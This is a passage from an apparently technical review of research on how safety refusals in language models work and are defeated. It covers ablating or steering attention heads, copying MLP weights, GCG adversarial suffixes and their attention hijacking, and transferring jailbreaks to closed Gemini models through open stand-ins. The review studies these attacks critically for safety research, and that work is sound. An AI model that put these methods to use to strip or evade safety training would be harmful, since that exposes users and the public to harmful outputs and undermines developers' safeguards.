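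Copying weights between models gives similar results. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models, one based on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. The researchers copied parts of the safer model into the other and tested each hybrid on up to 30 requests per benchmark that the safer model refused and the other answered.

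| Pair and copied weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The numbers are for refusals of harmful requests, which the researchers checked by hand. In every comparison, the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. They also transferred some unwanted refusals, and the DeepSeek hybrid with the new MLP weights refused 11 of 30 harmless requests.

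Copying weights shows where safety training made the changes that matter, but refusal may also depend on heads that safety training never changed, such as one that learned in pretraining to detect words like "rob". Zhou and colleagues found signs of this. When they replaced only Llama 2 Chat's attention weights with those of the pretrained Llama 2, the model stayed nearly as safe as before, although flattening one head could make it unsafe. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, which had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, also shared many of their top-ranked heads. Perhaps attention heads detect signs of harm using skills from pretraining, and safety training mostly changes how the MLPs use that information.

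Pretraining may contribute more to refusal than the ability to notice harm. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with only pretraining already refuse 15% to 48% of harmful requests, and that removing a circuit with under 1% of the parameters brings that close to zero. Removing the same proportion of random components has a much smaller effect.

Both circuit studies also ran their circuits with the rest of the model switched off, to show that a circuit is sufficient for refusal. In *SafeEvo*, every isolated circuit refused 100% of new harmful requests, far more than the full model it came from. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues kept about 0.3% of heads and 1.4% of neurons, and attack success was zero. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a fragment of a model that could only apologise or produce gibberish would also have an attack success rate of zero. To show that such a circuit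 recognises harm, researchers would have to check that it answers harmless requests.

### Reconciling the results

All the Llama models in these studies have 1,024 heads, so the head counts are directly comparable.

| Study and model | Heads changed | Share | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 1, chosen for each request | 0.1% | Attention flattened | Attack success from 4% to 64% |
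| Yin and colleagues, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.8% | Activity suppressed | From 0% to over 95% |
| Srivastava and Panda, Llama 3 8B | 20 | 2% | Output set to zero | 1 of 49 refusals lost |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 9% | Removed | From 0.8% to 60.2% |
| Chu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | about 307 | 30% | Output replaced | Success rate levels off near its maximum |

How the heads are chosen matters more than how many there are. Twenty heads chosen by their attention to the system prompt have almost no effect on refusal, while eight chosen using the refusal direction and their behaviour under jailbreaks account for nearly all of it. The single-head result is strong in Llama 2, weaker in Vicuna and absent in Kwon's small Qwen model.

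Zhou and colleagues and Srivastava and Panda both found that removing a head's output has little effect, while changing where heads attend has a large one. For heads chosen over a whole dataset, shrinking the output raised attack success in Llama 2 by at most 3 points, which is close to Srivastava and Panda's result. Kwon's results from zeroing single heads also fit this pattern. The two papers' headline claims ("one head breaks safety" and "removing twenty heads does nothing") seem to contradict each other because the papers use the word "ablation" for quite different operations.

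Compensation by other components could explain why removing heads often fails to stop refusal, and researchers have measured it directly in other settings. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared how much a head contributes to the next token's score with how much the score changes after ablation. If a head contributes 2 points and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, other components must have made up 1.5. In Pythia 1B, a small pretrained model, many heads in later layers showed this effect, though the repair was never perfect. Those measurements used ordinary text. The refusal experiments do not show how much repair takes place, and Srivastava and Panda infer repair from the survival of refusal after ablation.

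Compensation also has limits. Chu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both ended refusal by removing components outright, after selecting those components as a group. This would be expected if several parts of the network can compensate for each other's removal and the search finds most of them at once.

Some heads suppress refusal, which makes it harder to count the heads that refusal depends on. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies such heads in reasoning models, and ablating the top 3% brought the chance of a harmful answer below 10%. A large ablation may remove both heads that suppress refusal and heads that support it, so the net change in refusal can be smaller than the effect of removing either kind alone.

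Differences between graders probably explain less. Srivastava and Panda graded responses by refusal keywords, a method that counts gibberish as compliance. That could exaggerate the success of their attack, although they say it can't, but it could not hide a collapse of refusal after ablation. Grading matters more for the positive results, as the gap between 59% and 33% for Zhou and colleagues' method suggests.

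The evidence suggests that many heads pass on signs of harm, a few of them matter a great deal in some models, and the MLPs contribute much of the rest. It is evidence against a small group of heads that every good method would find. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) takes a different approach and finds a similar pattern, in which most heads contribute almost nothing to the refusal signal, a relatively small subset contributes more, and MLPs in late layers add to it.

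### An experiment that would decide the question

The studies change too many things at once. A decisive experiment would use one model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and test every way of choosing heads with every way of altering them. Researchers would choose heads on one set of requests and test them on another, with and without a system prompt, and compare the results with those from altering equal numbers of random heads in the same layers. They would read a sample of the answers and use harmless requests to check whether the model still works. The comparison could also include Wu and colleagues' attack, which disturbs heads chosen in yet another way.

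If refusal depends on a few heads, the different rankings should largely agree on which ones, and zeroing them should end refusal on new requests. If many heads can compensate for one another, zeroing a few should have little effect in a normal run. But it should lower the probability of refusal when researchers fix the rest of the network's activations at their values in the intact model, which prevents compensation. The difference between the two runs would measure the compensation that Srivastava and Panda assume.

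The claim about redirection needs a separate test. Researchers could record the attention weights of the twenty heads during a successful attack, then copy only those weights into a run with the plain request, which has no added tokens to influence the rest of the model. If the model complied, the misdirected attention of those heads would be the cause. If it still refused, the attack must work through something else.

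The main obstacle is computing time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their own score takes 6 hours to compute for Llama 2 on a large data-centre graphics card, while writing out full answers for every ablated head would take about 850 hours, or five weeks. The full cross-comparison would take several times as long as that, so researchers would have to use the faster scores to draw up a shortlist and generate full answers only for the heads on it.

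## Disturbing attention heads in Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5 and DeepSeek 7B

Most studies of attention heads so far used Llama models, occasionally with a Qwen or Mistral model for comparison. In *Depth Charge*, published in March 2026, Wu and colleagues ran the same head-level attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 1.5 7B Chat and DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat.

They hypothesize that safety training protects the shallow parts of a model and leaves deeper attention heads "insufficiently aligned". A developer who tests only with prompts would then see refusals and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. If the hypothesis is right, an attack on heads should succeed where prompt attacks fail, and the most vulnerable heads should be in the later layers. The results support the first prediction much better than the second.

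Wu and colleagues first train a linear probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, using examples that do not appear in their test sets. To choose which heads to target, they ablate each one and rank the heads by how much this reduces safety. During the attack, the chosen heads stay active, and the researchers shift the heads' activations slightly in the direction that the probe associates with harmless requests, without changing the wording of the request. They choose heads separately within each layer, which spreads the changes over the whole depth of the network.

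### Results on the three models

Wu and colleagues compared their attack with seven others. The table includes the three that came second at least once. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a refused request. SCAV shifts the activations of whole layers along a learned direction, and ConVA adapts a method for steering a model's values.

| Model | Test set | No attack | Attack on heads | Best other attack | Margin in points |
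|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 6% | 85% | 57% (PAIR) | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MaliciousInstruct | 1% | 87% | 68% (SCAV) | 19 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | JailbreakBench | 6% | 82% | 71% (SCAV) | 11 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | MaliciousInstruct | 3% | 86% | 85% (ConVA) | 1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | JailbreakBench | 29% | 91% | 85% (SCAV) | 6 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | MaliciousInstruct | 10% | 81% | 74% (SCAV) | 7 |

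The attack clearly works on all three models, but its lead over the alternatives varies. The six margins average 12 points (the abstract gives an improvement of 14%), and the smallest is one request in a hundred. The rounding of PAIR's scores suggests that it ran on only 30 requests, but even then the largest margin is too big to be luck.

The margins also depend on how well the other attacks were set up. On JailbreakBench, ConVA succeeded on 3% of requests to DeepSeek and a prompt attack called AutoDAN-Turbo on 13%, both well below the 29% success rate with no attack. An attack that makes a model less harmful has probably damaged its output or suits that model badly. ConVA was the strongest rival on Qwen's MaliciousInstruct test, so its failure on DeepSeek may have more to do with its configuration than with the method.

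Wu and colleagues also score how similar in meaning each answer is to the request, and treat this as a measure of whether the model completed the task. The score helps detect off-topic answers, but a refusal can score as high as a compliant answer. ConVA's 85% on Qwen came with a similarity of 0.40, against 0.81 for the attack on heads, so the one-point margin in that row probably understates the difference between the two methods. But similarity doesn't measure whether instructions are correct or usable, and neither of the paper's two measures tests whether the altered models still answer harmless questions properly.

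### How many heads the attack needs

Wu and colleagues conclude that changing "a minimal subset of attention heads" can get past a model's safety training, although their measurements suggest that the group of heads is much larger.

Wu and colleagues' success rate rose as they changed a larger share of the heads. On Qwen and DeepSeek, it was already fairly high at small shares and came close to its peak at 50% to 70% (512 to 717 of Qwen's 1,024 heads). On Llama 3.1, it barely rose until the share passed about 45%, or some 460 heads, and then quickly caught up with the other two. Chu and colleagues reached their plateau on the same Llama model with about 30% of heads, but they replaced the heads' outputs entirely, whereas Wu and colleagues only changed them slightly.

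Wu and colleagues calculate how strongly each head must be perturbed to change the probe's classification from harmful to harmless, and they confirm that the required strength increases as the number of heads falls. If that classification determined whether the model refused, strongly perturbing a few heads should have worked as well as weakly perturbing many. It worked less well, especially in Llama. This suggests that an attacker can change the probe's classification without getting the model to comply, which is the usual weakness of evidence from probes.

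The large share of heads also affects how much the ranking matters. Wu and colleagues tried a ranking that needs less computation, based on how accurately a probe could classify requests from each head's output alone. They also tried ranking heads across the whole model instead of within each layer.

| Ranking and selection | Llama, JB | Llama, MI | Qwen, JB | Qwen, MI | DeepSeek, JB | DeepSeek, MI |
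|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, within each layer | 85% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 91% | 81% |
| Probe accuracy, within each layer | 82% | 83% | 75% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Ablation, one list | 76% | 62% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 80% |
| Probe accuracy, one list | 81% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 88% | 77% |

(JB is JailbreakBench and MI is MaliciousInstruct.)

When Wu and colleagues chose heads within each layer, ranking by ablation beat ranking by probe accuracy by about 3 points on average, though it lost by 1 point on MaliciousInstruct with DeepSeek. When they ranked heads across the whole model in a single list, ablation did worse on average and lost by 21 points on MaliciousInstruct with Llama. Their table does not support their statement that the probe-based versions "consistently underperform".

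Part of the reason may be that any two lists that each contain 70% of a model's heads must share at least 40% of all its heads. If the comparisons used percentages in the range where the attack works best, the rankings would have selected many of the same heads. The direction in which the attack pushes activations may then matter more than the choice of heads. That would make the attack similar to SCAV, which also pushes activations along a learned direction but does so across whole layers. SCAV was the best alternative in four of the six tests.

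### Whether the vulnerable heads are deep

"Deep" can mean either inside the network rather than in the prompt, or in the network's later layers. Wu and colleagues count attacks on prompts and embeddings as shallow, and they place SCAV among the embedding attacks although it works on the activations of the model's layers. Their main comparison supports the weaker claim that changes inside a model can succeed where prompts fail, but it therefore doesn't compare early layers with late ones. On Llama 3.1, the four prompt attacks reached at most 57% on JailbreakBench and 67% on MaliciousInstruct.

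The stronger claim, about later layers, fits the paper's map of critical heads poorly. In Llama 3.1, the heads most often ranked as critical cluster around layer 7. In Qwen 1.5, they cluster around layer 5, with more in the lowest layers. Both models have 32 layers, so these clusters are in the first quarter of the network. Only DeepSeek LLM 7B, whose critical heads are spread over its middle and upper layers, seems to fit the hypothesis.

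The map also comes from the version with one list for the whole model, not the one behind the headline results, which takes heads from every layer by design. Wu and colleagues describe the one-list version's heatmaps inconsistently, once as showing a concentration in early layers and once as showing large changes in deeper ones. Both could be true if the method picks many heads in early layers and changes a few later ones by a large amount, but they do not draw that distinction.

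The map also looks suspicious because the ranking favours head 31, the last of the 32 heads in a layer, in all three models. Wu and colleagues suggest that this head gathers safety information just before the model produces a token. But the heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering doesn't reflect any order, so head 31 of layer 5 is no nearer to the output than head 0 of layer 5. There is also no obvious reason why heads with the same number would play the same role in three models that different companies trained separately. A quirk in how the software ranks heads, such as how it breaks ties, seems a likelier explanation, though confirming this would require checking the code.

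Other work on Llama also points to the early and middle layers. Yin and colleagues found that the heads jailbreaks suppressed were mostly early ones. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safer models into less safe ones and searched for the four-layer block whose MLP weights carried over the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two pairs of models and three sets of harmful requests.

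They also copied the attention and MLP weights together for halves of the network. Each figure below is the number of refusals out of 30 harmful requests.

| Pair and copied layers | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first half | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, first half | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, second half | 9 | 11 | 18 |

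The Llama rows are consistent with part of Wu and colleagues' premise, because in the second half of that model, safety training seems to have added little that could produce refusals by itself. The safer Llama here was a further fine-tune, not Meta's own release, so Meta's training may have had a different effect. But the critical heads in Wu and colleagues' map of Llama are close to layers 8 to 11, where refusal seems to be concentrated. Their attack may therefore work by disrupting the part of the model that produces refusals, rather than by finding a part that safety training missed.

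### Random heads do most of the work

*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, includes a test with randomly chosen heads to measure how much ranking the heads contributes. It also compares early, middle and late layers directly.

Much as Zhou and colleagues did, the researchers find the ten heads whose removal most changes the model's next-token prediction for each request. They silence those heads and add a small random vector to the residual stream. The vector is orthogonal to everything the silenced heads could have written, so those heads could neither produce nor cancel it. If a grader doesn't count the answer as harmful, the researchers rank the heads again and try again, up to ten times.

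On JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as grader, this succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 94% to Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium and 99% to Llama 3.1 70B. With GPT-5 as grader, the rates were 94%, 88% and 96%. In an additional test on Qwen 2.5 14B, the rates were 94.5% with GPT-4o and 88.4% with GPT-5. Successes took about two attempts on average. The study includes no DeepSeek model. It describes Llama 3.1 70B as safety-trained but links to the pretrained version, which has had no safety training. If the researchers ran that version, the 99% rate is little evidence of how safety training fails.

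They tested variants of the method on Phi-3 Medium with AdvBench requests. The rates are GPT-4o's.

| Variant | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8% |
| Late layers only | 96.1% |
| Middle layers only | 94.8% |
| Early layers only | 90.7% |
| Heads silenced, no vector added | 87.9% |
| Random heads | 81.4% |

In Pramanik and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with random heads, and choosing the right heads added 15 points. Most of the success therefore comes from disturbing the model and trying again, rather than from the choice of heads. Chu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Attack success barely rose when they replaced the outputs of their chosen heads with random numbers. The two controls differ, though, because Pramanik and colleagues randomised the heads instead of the values, kept the added vector and allowed several attempts.

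The layer comparison is the most direct test of depth, and it somewhat supports Wu and colleagues' hypothesis, since changing late layers succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than changing early ones. But changing early layers alone still succeeded nine times out of ten. The gap is also only slightly larger than an unexplained discrepancy in the study, which reports a success rate of 92.0% for the full method in its main results and 96.8% elsewhere, on the same model and benchmark.

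The important heads also change as the attack proceeds. In Phi-3 Medium, 81% of the top ten heads stayed the same between the first and second attempts, but only 68% between the first and the fourth. When Pramanik and colleagues ranked the heads once and reused that ranking for every attempt, the attack's success rate fell to 90.2%. A fixed map of safety heads, like the one Wu and colleagues drew for each model, may miss some of this variation.

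Two further problems make the success rates harder to trust. The graders saw only the answers, so they could not check whether an answer addressed the user's request. The study's example of a successful jailbreak of Llama 3.1 70B is a rambling reply with little practical content. The results under defences are also contradictory. With SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the prompt, attack success on Phi-3 Medium is 41.0% in one table and 95.6% in another, though both are for AdvBench with GPT-4o as grader. Readers cannot tell which figure is right.

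### What the comparison says about the families

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the three models differ most before anyone attacks them. DeepSeek LLM 7B complied with 29% of plain JailbreakBench requests, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5 each complied with 6%, a gap well beyond sampling error.

The attack nearly removes the differences between the models. It succeeds most often against DeepSeek on JailbreakBench (91%, against 85% for Llama and 82% for Qwen) and least often against DeepSeek on MaliciousInstruct (81%, against 87% and 86% for the other two). With 100 requests in each set, these differences could easily be chance. DeepSeek's JailbreakBench figure is also raised by the larger number of requests that succeeded without the attack. Assuming that requests which succeeded without the attack still succeeded with it, the attack turned 87% of DeepSeek's remaining JailbreakBench requests into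 successes, 84% of Llama's and 81% of Qwen's. These tests don't support ranking the model families by how well they resist an attack on their attention heads.

The models differed much more under prompt attacks. GCG succeeded on 3% of MaliciousInstruct requests to Llama 3.1 and 60% of those to Qwen 1.5, whereas the attack on heads succeeded on 87% and 86%. Llama's resistance to GCG evidently gave it no protection once the researchers could change its activations. This is probably the most useful result of the three-family comparison, and it doesn't depend on where the vulnerable heads are.

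The remaining differences are much harder to explain, because each family is represented by only one model and the models differ in many ways. DeepSeek released its model in November 2023, eight months before Llama 3.1, and trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion for Llama. Each company also used its own safety data and training methods. Any of these differences might explain DeepSeek's high rate of compliance with plain requests. Later models from DeepSeek and Alibaba need separate tests.

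Explanations based on how widely safety is spread through a model have the same problem. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers distribute safety mechanisms across the network. Srivastava and Panda's results give this some support. Gemma 2, whose high-scoring heads were spread over 14 layers, resisted their attack far better than Llama 3 and Mistral, whose high-scoring heads were more concentrated in early layers. In Wu and colleagues' study, however, DeepSeek had the most widely spread critical heads and the highest attack success rate on JailbreakBench. The two studies measure spread differently and cover only three models each, so neither is enough to settle whether spreading safety out makes a model harder to attack.

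Researchers could separate some of these factors with matched pairs like those of Zong and colleagues, by giving copies of one pretrained model different safety training and running the attack on each copy. If the critical heads were in different positions in different copies, safety training would be the cause. If they stayed around layer 7 in every copy of a Llama, their position would more likely come from pretraining or the architecture.

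## Attack prompts found with gradients, and whether they transfer

Attacks on directions and attention heads work only on a copy of the model that the attacker controls. White-box access also lets researchers use a model's gradients to search for an attack prompt without changing the model. Anyone can paste that prompt into any chatbot, including one whose weights are secret, so open models put closed ones at risk if the prompt still works there.

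A successful search proves that the unmodified model has at least one input that defeats its safety training, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no such input exists, because a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{51}$ ways to add ten tokens to a request.

### The search from 2023

The best-known search is GCG, which Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced in July 2023. They left the harmful request as it was and added a string of tokens, the suffix, after it. They didn't aim for any particular harmful answer. They looked for a suffix that made a compliant opening more likely, expecting that a model which had begun to comply would usually carry on. With $q$ as the request, $s$ as the suffix and $y^{*}$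 as the compliant opening, which is $H$ tokens long, the search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^{*}\mid q, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_\theta\big(y^{*}_t \mid q, s, y^{*}_{<t}\big)$$

Here $y^{*}_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the opening before token $t$. If a change to the suffix raises the probability of the opening from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from about 6.9 to about 4.6.

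A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a token can't change by a small amount, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of each substitution. GCG used these predictions to shortlist substitutions, ran the model to measure the true loss for some of them, kept the best one and repeated the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but picked one position in the suffix before looking for substitutions, whereas GCG considered all positions at once. This seemingly minor change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% when the goal was to make Vicuna produce an exact harmful string.

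The researchers searched for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, by adding up the losses for several requests. They did the same across several open models, hoping the suffix would also work on models whose weights they couldn't access.

### Llama and Qwen under the same attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences under one set of rules. Earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups, and with keyword grading, changing only the number of tokens a model generated before grading could change the success rate by up to 30%. In HarmBench's tests, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 79.5% of requests to Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues later compared their weight edit with the HarmBench results.

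One possible reason is that Llama 2's safety training included preference optimisation and early Qwen's did not. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that models trained with preference optimisation were much harder to jailbreak in this way, even when the search ran directly on the target model. The two models' different default system prompts may also have contributed.

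Newer models show a similar gap. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised each suffix for one request and tried it on hundreds of others. The average suffix succeeded on 2.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% of requests to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested four models and found that suffixes transferred to new requests most often in Qwen 2.5 3B and least often in Llama 3.2 1B.

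Model size probably doesn't explain the gap. The Qwen model was smaller in the first comparison and larger in the second, and Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness did not depend on size. Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen 2.5 was also trained with it. The gap appears in three studies with different graders, so it is probably real, but its cause is unknown. *Depth Charge* found no such gap for attacks on activations.

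### How a suffix takes over the template tokens

Most optimised suffixes look like gibberish, so reading them doesn't explain why they work. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on a small Qwen model. With the suffix added, harmful requests activated the refusal direction much less. The attention heads that normally contributed most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

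Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. When they blocked the route to the chat template tokens just before the answer, almost every jailbreak failed. Blocking the other routes usually made no difference.

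The suffix must do more than produce the compliant opening it was optimised for. To test this, the researchers wrote such an opening into the answer themselves, and most of the jailbreaks that had worked with it in place failed once the same route was blocked again. In a further test on 300 pairs of prompts, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed attempt at the same request. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

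To measure how much the suffix contributes at the last template token, they split the attention output there into the parts that come from different earlier tokens. If $\mathbf{Y}$ is the total output of one layer's attention and $\mathbf{Y}_T$ is the part from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{Y}_T \cdot \mathbf{Y}}{\lVert \mathbf{Y} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the total is (3, 4), with the suffix contributing (3, 3) and the request (0, 1). The suffix's dominance is then 21/25, or 0.84, and the request's is 4/25, or 0.16. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

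GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak. In one example, the contribution of the harmful request faded from about layer 7, and after layer 15 the suffix supplied most of the output. Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer with the strongest link. The correlation held when the researchers looked only at prompts the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

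They also changed the dominance directly. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average suffix's success rate from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's input to the template tokens lowered the success rate.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after |
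|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% |

(The first column doesn't mean that the models are equally vulnerable. Ben-Tov and colleagues assembled each set from prompts with varied past success, and all three sets started at about 60%.)

These interventions are good evidence that attention capture causes much of the effect. It doesn't seem to cause all of it, since nearly a quarter of the prompts still worked on Llama. The detailed tracing covered only one small Gemma model, with fewer checks on the other two models.

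Attention capture also explains how a suffix can prevent refusal without hiding the request's harmfulness from the model. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations on the request's own words or anything the model computed there about harm. It interferes later, at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the signal for refusal.

### The push away from refusal

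Ball and colleagues measured the effect on the refusal direction. For each of four models they made 100 suffixes for every JailbreakBench request and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. The main quantity they measured was the push, the amount by which a suffix lowers an activation's score along the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}} \cdot \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

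With the direction (1, 2) from the earlier example, a harmful request with the activation (5, 5) scores 15. If a suffix changes the activation to (6, 2), the score drops to 10, so the push is 5. The activation has also moved sideways by (2, −1), a distance of about 2.2 at right angles to the refusal direction. The researchers also recorded this sideways movement.

When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high in Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 times as high in Llama 2 7B. When the researchers considered the factors together, the push was the strongest predictor in three of the four models. The exception was Vicuna 13B, where how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix mattered more. Sideways movement helped in two models and hurt in the other two. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether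 a suffix for one would work on the other.

The link between push and success is less informative than it looks, because the activation along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt largely reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A suffix that lowers it would therefore be expected to go with fewer refusals. Searching for suffixes with a larger push is a better test. On Llama 3.2, this raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (1.4% to 2.1%). The gain was small, and weighting the push too heavily gave worse results than ordinary GCG.

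### Whether the prompts work on other models

The 2023 paper attracted attention mainly because its suffixes transferred to other models. Zou and colleagues optimised them on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2. The rate on Anthropic's Claude was only 2.1%. They suggested that the suffixes transferred so well to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

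Meade, Patel and Reddy tested suffixes across 13 open models the next year and found that transfer was inconsistent. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on which models an attacker pairs. In that case, the 84% figure shows what can happen when the open model has learned from the closed one, but is not a reliable guide to other pairs.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests, so their results cover much more than suffixes found with gradients. Each model answered every prompt ten times. They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average StrongREJECT score of those answers, and its success as the highest score.

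They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. They then divided the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in either. If the two models' lists share 50 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works even when the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

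A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not rule out a successful attack.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They fine-tuned a "student" model on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training. They never asked the target a harmful question. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the student and Gemma 2 27B as the target, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the target after this training, and so did new suffixes optimised on the student.

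This resembles the relation between Vicuna and ChatGPT. It matters for closed models because a hosted service readily gives harmless answers, which can be used to train a student. But the experiment targeted only open models, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on closed ones. Training a student on a third model's answers would also help check that the gain comes from similarity to the target and not from extra fine-tuning.

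Similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions and transfer can work better in one. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 much more often than the reverse. They describe this as transfer from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one, but Qwen may simply be easy to jailbreak with almost any suffix. Either way, an attacker who finds a prompt on a weak open model has less reason to expect it to work on a stronger closed one.

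### Open models as stand-ins for Gemini

*NeuroStrike* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, NDSS 2026) is the most direct recent test on closed models. The researchers first searched open models for MLP neurons whose activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. These "safety neurons" made up under 0.6% of the neurons in the layers concerned, and setting them to zero raised average attack success on 11 models from 12.1% to 76.9%. Zeroing neurons found in one model also worked in fine-tuned versions of it, where average attack success rose from 25.1% to 78.5%.

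Outsiders can't switch off neurons in a closed model, so for closed models the researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests. They first trained this generator on known jailbreaks, then rewarded it when a rewritten request worked on an open-weight stand-in. When a request failed, they rewarded the generator for keeping activity in the stand-in's safety neurons low, which showed how close the attempt had come. Unlike GCG, this method produces readable prompts and doesn't use gradients to pick tokens.

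The table compares the resulting prompts with plain requests, existing handwritten jailbreaks, and Puzzler, an attack that approaches a request indirectly and adapts to the target's replies.

| Target | Stand-in | Plain requests | Handwritten jailbreaks | Generator | Puzzler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 | 0.8% | 15.7% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemma 3 | 1.0% | 15.6% | 49.2% | 86.1% |
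| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 55.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B | 10.6% | 24.6% | 79.9% | 94.0% |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.6% | 6.3% | 78.9% | 97.2% |

Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues report an average of 63.7% on "five black-box models", but only the three Gemini models are closed, and their average is 53%. The other two models are open. For Gemma, the stand-in and the target are the same model, so the attack prompts didn't have to transfer. QwQ 32B is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen 2.5 32B.

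Even 53% may overestimate how often a harmful request succeeds. The researchers say they sent the target only prompts that had already worked on the stand-in, but they did not filter the plain requests this way. They also used Llama Guard 3 both to reward the generator during training and to grade the final answers. A generator trained this way can learn to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 flags, whether or not they are harmful. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues had warned against evaluating an attack with the measure it was optimised on.

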